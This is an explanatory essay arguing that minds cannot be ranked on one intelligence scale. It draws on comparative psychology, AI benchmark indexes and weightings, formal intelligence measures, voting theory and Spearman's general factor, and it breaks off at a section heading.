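# Why a single ranking of general intelligence is unjustified: evidence from animals and AI models

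## What does it mean to rank minds on one scale?

A single-axis ranking of intelligence is an ordering that places any mind above, below or level with any other. People assume such a ranking in everyday talk about animals, people and AI models, as when they say that a dog is smarter than a fish or that this year's model is smarter than last year's. An impressive result on one task then looks like a sign of a high rank.

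Two cases fit that reading poorly. The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, has outdone chimpanzees and orangutans at learning one food-choice task, but hardly anyone would conclude that the fish is smarter than the apes. In late October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had the best score on a coding test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. Yet it scored only 46 overall in a table published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), where the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. People more readily draw that kind of conclusion about the AI model, though the inference has the same form.

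Here, a task is a problem whose outcome an observer can check, and a score is a number for how well a mind did on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. An index is a single number made by adding weighted scores from several benchmarks. For example, the fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index uses nine benchmarks and gives a quarter of the weight each to office-type knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up a tenth of the total, so ranking first on it changes the overall number only a little.

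A profile is the list of a mind's scores on separate abilities before they are added together. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but 45% on a set of research-level physics questions, 37% on a broad expert exam and 34% on scientific research tasks. The leader, Claude Opus 5.5, also had an uneven profile. It came first on three of the nine benchmarks, and five other models came first on the other six.

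A coding-specialised model is one that its developer trained or tuned mainly to write and repair software. Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that description loosely at best, because Moonshot's announcement lists improvements in financial research and 3D creation as well as coding. The Tribune's *China's Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* carried the announcement.

General intelligence is harder to define. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that some people define artificial general intelligence by benchmark results, and others by a system's inner workings, its economic impact or "vibes". One definition that applies to both animals and machines is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. By that definition, generality means breadth and comes in degrees, but it remains an open question whether the breadth of two very different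 minds can be ranked on one scale.

### The ladder of nature

The oldest version of this scale ranks species, and IntroPsych's *Early Comparative Psychology* traces it back nearly 2,400 years to Aristotle's Great Scale of Nature, or *scala naturae*. Medieval Christian and Islamic thinkers extended it to run from God through angels, humans, animals and plants down to minerals. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour across species, inherited the animal part. From Darwin's day until about the 1930s, they assumed that species could be ranked from stupidest to brightest, and they called this ranking the phylogenetic scale.

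In 1958 the psychologist Harry Harlow still placed animals on a single scale. He proposed that learning problems have a rough order of difficulty and that animals' success at them would roughly follow their positions on the scale. Bitterman (1965), in *The Evolution of Intelligence*, challenged part of this view with experiments on animals from fish to monkey. The results suggested differences in kind and not only in degree, but the comparison still kept the animals in the old order.

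In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell criticized the order itself, using Bitterman's work as their example. Every living species sits at the tip of its own branch of the evolutionary tree, so a series such as fish, rat, monkey and human is not a line of ancestors, and a trend across it does not show how intelligence evolved. They called such comparisons capricious and concluded that comparative psychology had no valid theory behind it.

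In reply, Greenberg (1995) defended a modified scale in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*. It grades species by how complex their nervous systems are and how flexibly they behave, regardless of ancestry. Greenberg built on a five-level hierarchy by Ethel Tobach and T. C. Schneirla, which runs from "taxis" (roughly, direct movement towards or away from a stimulus) to a "psychosocial" level that includes all primates. Greenberg wanted to split that top level into three: primates without language, apes that use some language, and humans.

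The reply is partly right, because one can rank living species on a trait without making any claim about descent, just as one can rank buildings by height. Hodos and Campbell refuted the ladder as an account of descent, but whether living species differ along one trait worth calling intelligence has to be settled by measurement. Greenberg's grades look weak on that question, because Greenberg concedes that the criteria for a grade are partly subjective, and the proposed refinement puts humans alone on the top step.

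Researchers still use something like the ladder. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* describes a dominant paradigm in which researchers treat flexibility, self-control and problem solving as quantities that vary continuously across the tree of life, and liken differences between species to differences in intelligence between people. In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail challenged the ordering with the null hypothesis that vertebrate species other than humans do not differ in amount of intelligence. *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* rejects that hypothesis based on evidence from birds, but agrees with one of Macphail's complaints, that the field believed humans rank first and their closest relatives next without having properly tested it.

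### From IQ to superintelligence

IQ scores rank people on a single scale by combining their results on several kinds of test question. Test makers set the scale so that the average person in a reference population gets 100 and about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. An IQ of 130 therefore describes a person's position relative to other people, rather than an amount of something, as a weight in kilograms does.

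Writers on AI extended the scale beyond humans, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) collect the main statements in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. In 1965, I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities, and predicted that it would design still better machines. In 2005, Ray Kurzweil used "narrow AI" for systems that perform a specific function at human level or better, and expected them to broaden gradually. In 2014, Nick Bostrom placed the best AI of the time far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability". He imagined a system roughly matching a human, then matching all of humanity combined, and then reaching "strong superintelligence".

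Writers in this tradition all recognized narrow strengths. Bostrom noted that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators beat people at arithmetic. Bats and calculators still ranked low on the line because they could do little else.

Good's machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, so it ranks above them on this line no matter how much each activity counts. A machine at "rough parity" is better at some activities and worse at others, so its rank depends on, for example, how much skill at arithmetic makes up for weaker common sense. Bostrom's story of a system that climbs through parity therefore assumes that there is a reasonable way to weigh such abilities against each other.

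In May 2026 a site called AI IQ, by the entrepreneur Ryan Shea, put the human number directly on AI models. As VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* describes the method, the site sorted 12 benchmarks into four groups (abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning), converted each raw score into an implied IQ by means of hand-calibrated curves, and took the plain average of the four groups:

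$$IQ = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(IQ_{\text{abstract}} + IQ_{\text{math}} + IQ_{\text{prog}} + IQ_{\text{acad}}\right)$$

AI IQ ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 highest, at about 136. A separate project, TrackingAI, gives models a Mensa test of abstract pattern recognition, and its scores do not agree well with AI IQ's. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 131 on AI IQ and 141 on TrackingAI's Mensa test. Since no AI model belongs to the population that defines a score of 100, the comparison with people depends entirely on the hand-calibrated curves.

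Some users found the charts helpful for following a crowded market. Others objected that AI is "far too jagged" for a single number, meaning that its abilities are more uneven than a human's. One critic gave the example of GPT-5.5, which scored near the maximum on a hard test of academic knowledge but still failed half the time on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks.

### Three claims against the single scale

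Critics of the single scale tend to make several claims at once. An essay in The New Atlantis quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who asks readers to rank eight animals, including an octopus, a cat, a parrot and a gorilla, from least to most intelligent. Kelly points out that no scientific evidence for such a ranking exists, and infers that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That inference goes too far, because a machine that did better than people at everything, as Good imagined, would be smarter than humans in a plain sense, even if an octopus and a cat could not be ranked against each other.

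At least three claims are in play, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The most modest claim is that one task cannot establish a mind's place on the scale. This could be true even if a perfect scale existed, just as one exam question cannot establish a student's overall grade. The task may draw on a skill that helps with little else. AI developers can also tailor their models to the test, and Epoch AI, a research group that compiles its own index, warns that the index overestimates some models for this reason.

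A model's rank can depend on the choice of tests even when the ranking combines many of them. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from fourth place to ninth within about a week of its debut, although the model itself had not changed, when Artificial Analysis replaced the fourth version of its index with the fifth. One possible reason is that the new version relies more on private questions, which developers cannot prepare their models for in advance. Another, which Pearl takes from the physicist Stephen Hsu, is that Chinese laboratories had not made mathematics and science a priority. The first explanation would mean that the old ranking was partly a measurement error. The second would mean that the two versions rewarded different strengths, which makes it less clear that either was wrong.

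That leads to a stronger claim: no set of weights for combining tasks is uniquely right. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter offered a formal measure of intelligence in 2007 that makes the role of weights easy to see. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, write it as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

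Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. Fixing the weights gives every agent a score, so any two agents can be compared. But agents with different strengths can swap places when the weights change, so a claim to have found the single correct ranking is only as strong as the argument for its weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that no such argument can succeed. Artificial Analysis does not really try to show that its index is uniquely correct. It calls the index "a helpful synthesis" that may not apply to every use, and argues that it is more useful than any rival.

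People who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, as even the essay in The New Atlantis acknowledges in a postscript. This makes the boldest claim, that minds have no general ability that helps across a wide range of tasks, look doubtful for people. Psychologists summarise the pattern with the general factor, or *g*, a statistic for what the scores on many tests have in common within a population.

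The two weaker claims can be true while this one is false. In the decathlon, similarly, a generally fit athlete tends to do better at running, jumping and throwing, so general fitness is real. But officials still need a points table to combine metres and seconds into one score, and they have revised that table several times. A single javelin throw is also a poor guide to the final standings.

One good defense of a single scale is that a general ability, if it exists, might determine how much each task counts. Tasks that track the ability more closely would get more weight. This would work across all minds only if people, other animals and AI models shared the same ability, and the same tasks tracked it in each group. A general factor in human test scores does not establish that. Researchers have to look for a general factor separately in other animals and in AI models, and then check whether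 it is the same across groups.

One can also accept both weaker claims without rejecting all comparisons of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues contrast "realists", who hold that intelligence is a single capacity measurable in all systems, with "pluralists", who hold that it is many capacities with no common measure. A strict pluralist regards comparisons of intelligence between, say, an ant and a chess program as meaningless. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that if every strategy that works in its own niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. A middle position is to say that one system is more intelligent than another *at a given task*, which doesn't require ranking all systems on a single scale.

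### From ability to values

People also infer that a very capable mind must have deeper values. Value depth, a working term and not a standard measure, covers how consistently a system's values hold across situations and under pressure, how well reasons connect them, and how well they extend to new cases.

Value depth is separate from how much a being matters, so a person or a machine could matter a great deal and have shallow values, or the reverse. According to the essay in The New Atlantis, eugenicists a century ago used low IQ scores to argue for forced sterilisation, but belief in *g* has no logical link to such scales of personal worth. The essay also expresses doubt that verbal fluency and quick thinking go with moral excellence, which is closer to value depth.

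Even a perfect scale of intelligence would not show whether a system keeps to its values. If a model repairs software better than any engineer, we still can't tell from its coding score whether it would drop its stated values when a user pressures it. Better reasoning may tend to make values more coherent, but finding out requires testing the values themselves, by applying pressure and posing cases that are new to the system.

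## Can scores on many tasks be combined into one ranking without arbitrary choices?

Two minds can be ranked without weighting the tasks if one *dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. I. J. Good's imagined machine, for example, would dominate people. Ranking minds only by dominance gives a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked because neither mind dominates the other.

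The fifth version of the Artificial Analysis index shows how many pairs that can be. Its nine benchmarks have six different leaders, even though it compares only language models, where the better ones might be expected to do better on every benchmark. The weights and units in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Weight | Unit of the score | Leader |
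|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Office projects | 15% | Elo rating | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812) |
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating business software | 5% | Objectives completed | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | Answers that pass every check | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 15% | Tests plus an AI judge | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
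| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs in a computer terminal | 10% | Tasks passed | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research tasks | 15% | Tasks passed | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | Questions solved | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 15% | Accuracy (10%), avoiding false answers (5%) | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
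| HLE-Diamond | Expert exam | 10% | Questions solved | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

One model dominates another only if it scores at least as well on every task. Each of the six models has the top score on at least one task, so, barring ties for first place, none dominates another and all 15 pairs remain unranked.

Dominance can still rank models that are further apart. Opus 5.5 beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 46% to 28% on FrontierCode and by 59% to 13% on Terminal-Bench-Science, and it dominates if it is also ahead on the other seven benchmarks. But adding tasks can't rank the unranked pairs, because once each of two animals or models has beaten the other on some task, neither can dominate.

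### How the weights decide the order

A weighted sum gives every mind a total, so it can compare any two minds. If all the weights are positive, a mind that dominates another also gets the higher total. In any other pair with different profiles, each mind does better than the other on some task, and either mind comes out ahead if nearly all the weight goes on a task it does better. So changing the weights can reverse the order of exactly those pairs that dominance leaves unranked.

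Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are such a pair. Opus scored 46 on FrontierCode, 68 on HLE-Diamond and 59 on Terminal-Bench-Science. Astra scored 42, 64 and 63. Opus is therefore 4 points ahead on coding and on the exam, and 4 points behind on science. If science has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, then

$$\text{Opus's lead} = 4(1-w) - 4w = 4 - 8w$$

Opus leads by about 1.3 points when the three tests have equal weights. The index weights them in the ratio 15 to 10 to 15, which makes $w$ 0.375 and reduces the lead to 1 point. The models tie at $w = 0.5$, and Astra leads at higher values.

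The order on the full index also depends on the weights. Opus scored 58 and Astra 57, but Astra is ahead on both science benchmarks, which make up a quarter of the total. If the share of science rose to roughly 35% and the other three categories shrank in proportion, Astra would overtake Opus. The figure is rough because Artificial Analysis rounds its totals and Astra's physics score comes from a different effort setting. It's hard to see why 25% would be right for a measure of intelligence and 35% wrong. Even equal weighting depends on how someone drew the categories. If physics were a category of its own, equal weights would count science twice.

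The mix of questions within a benchmark also weights the skills it tests. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Opus and Astra both scored 78% on reasoning, but Opus scored 58% on knowledge and Astra scored 50%. Opus therefore leads on the full exam, but the two would have tied if the exam had contained only reasoning questions.

The order of Opus and Astra is easy to flip because their scores are close. When the gap is larger, the order can stay the same under a wide range of weights. A less strict rule than dominance could therefore rank one mind above another if it scores higher under every set of weights that someone could reasonably defend. For instance, if nobody thought science should count for more than 40% of the combined score on the three tests, Opus would rank above Astra. This rule ranks more pairs than dominance does, but it still gives only a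 partial order, and people have to agree on which weights are reasonable.

### What a point is worth

Adding scores also assumes that, after weighting, a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often a competitor beats the others. Someone has to choose a formula to convert 1812 Elo points into a number that can be added to a percentage score such as 46%.

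The problem remains when all the scores are percentages. The full version of CritPt has 70 physics questions, and Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. Astra solved 72% of the remaining 40, and Opus solved 61%. If both would also solve the 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and about 78% on the full set. Dropping those questions would then widen the gap from about 6 points to 11, which affects the difference between their total scores as much as nearly doubling the weight of physics would. There was a good reason to drop them, since questions that every strong model solves don't help distinguish strong models, but that reason is unrelated to how much physics should count.

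Zhang and Hardt (2024) similarly argue, in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, that averaging scores rewards developers more for working on tasks where progress is easier. They also added random errors to the answer keys of some tasks in the popular OpenLLM leaderboard. Such noise leaves the order of the models on each task the same, but it changed the overall ranking considerably.

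A common way to put different tests in the same units is to express each score as its distance from the average model's score, divided by the typical spread between models. However, the result then depends on which other models are in the comparison, because adding several weak models changes both the average and the spread.

Anyone ranking models must first decide what counts as one model. Developers now let users set how much effort a model puts into a task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at low effort, at $0.98 per task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 per task. At low effort it ranks just below Claude Haiku 5.5 at maximum effort, which scored 36. The gap between effort levels also depends on the choice of tests. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it grew from 10 points to 20 when Artificial Analysis replaced the previous version of the index.

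### Letting the tasks vote

Using only the order of the models on each task avoids the problem of units. Combining those orders is like counting ranked votes, with tasks as the voters and models as the candidates.

This brings in a famous result by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates, no voting rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking while also meeting three mild-looking conditions:

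- No single voter dictates the result.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters rank those two.

Benchmarks that work by votes tend to break the last condition. Many of them rank models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models. Four tasks rank the models A, B, C; three rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. Counting wins over all pairs and tasks, A and B tie with 10 each, and C has 7.

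A fourth model, D, now joins the comparison and ranks directly behind B on every task. B gains nine wins over D, but A gains only six, because D beats A on the three tasks where A comes last. B now leads A by 19 wins to 16, although the order of A and B is the same as before on every task. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for A, apparently an error that doesn't affect the outcome.) When they took the top fifth of the models on HELM, a real benchmark, and added the weaker ones, the order of the top models also changed.

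Zhang and Hardt then measured 18 benchmarks and found that the more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more easily irrelevant changes altered its overall ranking. Copying a single task many times makes a perfectly stable benchmark, but it measures no more than that one task does. This trade-off is awkward for anyone who wants to rank general intelligence, because the varied tasks are there to measure generality.

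A majority vote among criteria can also fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, for which HELM also records how long models take and how long their answers are. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. The vote therefore forms a cycle, in which each of these older models beats one of the others and loses to the other. Gordienko and colleagues searched over different sets of three criteria and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

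But the paper mainly argues that a consistent ranking is sometimes possible. Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible pattern of votes, whereas a rule for combining benchmark scores only has to work for the patterns that occur. One helpful pattern is *single-peakedness*, where the models can be lined up so that each criterion has a best spot on the line, and models rank lower on that criterion the further they are from that spot in either direction. Majority voting then gives a consistent ranking. The pattern held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and criteria checked, or about 41%.

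Consistent rankings are possible fairly often, and Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a single scale. But a consistent ranking still depends on the choice of criteria. Each criterion gets one vote, so adding a second measure of speed gives speed two votes.

### Is any set of weights uniquely right?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect no set of weights to be uniquely right. To show why, they ask readers to imagine building a formula for intelligence. This would require listing every type of cognitive task, weighting each type, measuring a system on all of them and combining the results. The formula could include a penalty so that brilliance at one thing can't make up for incompetence at something important. Suppose one such formula, which they call Model X, gives a system an intelligence of 3.56. There will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

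Part of the difficulty is deciding which tasks to include. Picking out objects in a cluttered scene takes very complex processing, and engineers found it hard to reproduce in computers, but it is unclear whether it belongs in the same measure as verbal puzzles. Leaving out vision would omit a large part of human cognition, and including it requires choosing how much weight to give it. A similar problem arises with existing knowledge and the ability to reason about something new. Both help a mind reach its goals, but there is no obvious way to decide how much of one is worth a given amount of the other.

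This argument challenges others to find better reasons for some set of weights, but it doesn't prove that none exist. Chilson and Schwitzgebel grant that a measurable general ability underlying performance in many domains would solve part of the problem, which is one reason the general factor in human test scores matters. They also accept that some comparisons aren't arbitrary. They say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", which is close to ranking a pair only when all reasonable weights agree.

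They apply the same reasoning to failures, arguing that one odd failure doesn't disprove general intelligence any more than one brilliant result establishes it. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will confuse, for example, a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program understands nothing. A mistake that no human would make might well show that the program is far below human level if intelligence were a single quantity, but if intelligence consists of many abilities, the mistake shows a blind spot. People have blind spots too, and nobody concludes from optical illusions that humans lack general intelligence.

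### Weighting environments by simplicity

The most ambitious attempt to supply the weights is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted a measure that favours no culture or species, so they took each weight $w_\mu$ in their sum from the theory of computation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

An environment $\mu$ responds to each action of the agent $\pi$ with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a reward if it guesses right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, but a good agent would notice if the coins were biased and change its guess.

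The set $E$ contains only environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

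Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many, so they give simpler ones more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. For example, the expected answer to "2, 4, 6, 8, ..." is 10, even though a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

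Some of the resulting rankings are sensible. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because it does well only at chess, which has a small weight. A basic program that tries actions and keeps a table of which ones worked scores higher, because it can pick up simple patterns in almost any task. Humans' position is unclear. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people might do no better than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the senses.

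No computer can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. This alone is not an objection to the definition, since a quantity can be well defined and still hard to measure.

The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more formally on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Translating a program from one machine to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but even 20 extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and that they had no elegant solution.

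In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores as close to the maximum as one likes. AIXI, a theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on the reference machine used to define it, but can score almost zero on another.

The proof for AIXI uses an environment in which the action AIXI chooses first leads to zero reward forever and any other action leads to full reward forever. With a reference machine on which that environment has a very short program, the environment gets nearly all the weight. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

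They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment forever rewards the first agent's choice and punishes the second's from the first point where their actions differ, and another environment does the opposite. Dominance can therefore rank agents only after someone excludes some environments.

Excluding such contrived machines may reduce the problem, but a score free of arbitrary choices would still need a definition of "natural". Legg and Hutter suggest using only simple machines, and they expect that switching between them would matter little for highly intelligent agents. They also report that their rankings of basic agents weren't very sensitive to the choice among natural machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their own proofs are unnatural, but they describe the known attempt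 to define "natural" as unsuccessful. One could require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

Even with a perfectly natural machine, weighting environments by simplicity would still need a justification. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those below 100 bits determines almost the whole score. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The principle is a good guide for choosing between hypotheses that fit the same data, but that doesn't establish that success in a simple environment shows more intelligence than success in a complex one.

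### Weighting by how efficiently a mind learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher, took a different approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill is the wrong thing to add up, because developers can buy it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 had trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. For Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into new skills. In slightly simplified notation:

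$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{B_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

Here $T$ is a task, and the scope is the range of tasks under consideration. $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. $C$ is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and $p_C$ is the probability of that course. $G_{T,C}$ measures how much the test situations differ from the training. $B_T$ is the relevant knowledge built into the system at the start, and $E_{T,C}$ is the relevant new information it receives during training. If two systems reach the same skill on an equally novel task, but one needed half as much built-in knowledge and experience in total, the task adds twice as much to that system's score.

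Chollet's measure deals with one flaw in adding up skills, because a developer can't raise the score simply by supplying more practice. But it still depends on a choice of weights, the values $\omega_T$, which Chollet calls subjective. The scope of tasks matters just as much. If it covers only programming, a coding-specialised model could outrank a model that learns everything else faster.

Chollet accepts this and rejects a single absolute scale. In his view, a measure of intelligence has to start from a particular range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range that people can currently assess meaningfully. Human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They handle two-dimensional puzzles well, have more trouble in three dimensions, and are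 nearly helpless in four.

### Does equal weighting help?

The *no-free-lunch theorem* states that any two search or learning algorithms perform equally well on average when every possible problem has the same weight.

If all possible sequences count equally, every learner gets the same average score at predicting them, so the scores can't rank the learners. For example, suppose a program is given the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and has to predict the next digit. Half of all possible sequences that begin this way continue with 0 and half with 1. A program that follows the pattern is therefore right half the time, and so is a program that always predicts 1. The first does better only in a world where patterns tend to continue.

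The theorem doesn't rule out broad ability, because the real world isn't a uniform draw from all possible problems. As Chollet and others point out, the world has stable physical laws and many other regularities, and a learner that exploits them has a broad advantage. But that advantage depends on which problems the learner faces. A fish on a reef, a person in an office and a coding model face different mixtures of problems, and the theorem doesn't identify one mixture as the right one for comparing all three.

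The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports on a public argument over this in December 2025 between two leading AI researchers, LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models come close to being such systems.

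Hassabis seems right that a mind can be very general without being equally good at everything. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*, LeCun and his co-authors use the theorem in a later paper against definitions that claim true generality, and object that definitions limited to human abilities aren't general. Neither objection applies to generality as a matter of degree. But what a system could learn in theory doesn't help to rank anything. If brains and AI models can both learn whatever is computable, given unlimited time and data, they are equal in that respect. They differ in how much they learn with limited time and data, and that depends on the problems.

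Even critics of the word "intelligence" have to choose how to weight tasks. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose dropping the word and measuring generality, which they first define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. The distribution determines how much each task counts, so it is a set of weights. They also object to relying on the average, because two systems can have the same average while one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest ones. They recommend looking at how success changes with difficulty, because the average doesn't show which of the two will cope better when the mixture of tasks changes.

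## What does the general factor in human test scores show?

A general ability might give us a way to decide how much each task counts, and the best evidence for one comes from mental tests on people. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common.

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolboys' results in four subjects with their musical talent and their ability to hear small differences in pitch. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if high scores on one go with low scores on the other. All 15 of Spearman's correlations were positive.

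| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. It appears in many populations and doesn't depend on the exact choice of tests, as van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006).

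Spearman also noticed that the numbers fall in a regular order. Classics has the highest correlation with every other measure, and French comes next. A single common ability would produce such an order. Suppose each measure depends partly on the common ability and partly on influences of its own. If $\lambda_i$ is the correlation of measure $i$ with the common ability, then

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

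and for any four measures it follows that $r_{13}r_{24} = r_{14}r_{23}$. For classics, French, English and music, the two products are 0.44 and 0.42, which is close. For French, English, mathematics and pitch they are 0.36 and 0.42. An exact match would be surprising in any case, because the pitch figures come from only 22 boys.

Spearman concluded that different kinds of mental activity all depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allowed for many causes instead of one, and whether there was one cause or many later became the main point of dispute. Musical talent correlated with every school subject, but there were exceptions, such as the best musician in the school, who was far from the top intellectually.

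### From correlations to a single number

Factor analysis is a family of methods for summarising a table of correlations with a few numbers. A closely related method, principal component analysis, is easier to do by hand. It puts all the tests on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. It then finds the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person.

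Take three tests, each of which correlates at 0.5 with the other two. Nothing distinguishes the tests, so they get equal weights of $1/\sqrt{3}$, which makes the squared weights add up to 1. The variance of the weighted sum is then

$$\frac{(1+1+1) + 6 \times 0.5}{3} = 2$$

The 1s are the variances of the tests, and 0.5 appears six times because each of the three pairs of tests counts twice. The tests have a total variance of 3, so the first component accounts for 67% of it. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would account for only 33%.

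Factor analysis proper separates what the tests share from what is unique to each. A test's correlation with a factor is its *loading*. In this example, each test's loading on the common factor is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71, because the loadings of any two tests multiply to give their observed correlation of 0.5. The squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for, here 50%. The component's 67% is higher because the weighted sum also includes some of the variance unique to each test.

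Two people can have the same summary score and different profiles. Suppose the three tests cover vocabulary, arithmetic and picturing how shapes look from another angle, all scored on an IQ-like scale. One person scores 110, 100 and 90, and another scores 90, 100 and 110. Both average 100 and have the same score on the first component, but each outscores the other on one test. A publisher hiring an editor would have some reason to prefer the first person, and an architect's office might prefer the second.

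Gaps of that size are common. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and scores follow the usual bell curve, nearly one person in five scores at least 20 points higher on one test than on the other. People who score 130 on one test average 115 on the other, and about one in eight of them score below 100 on it. So even among people, a very high score on one test is good evidence of above-average ability on another, but weak evidence of equally high ability.

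### What g predicts and what the algebra guarantees

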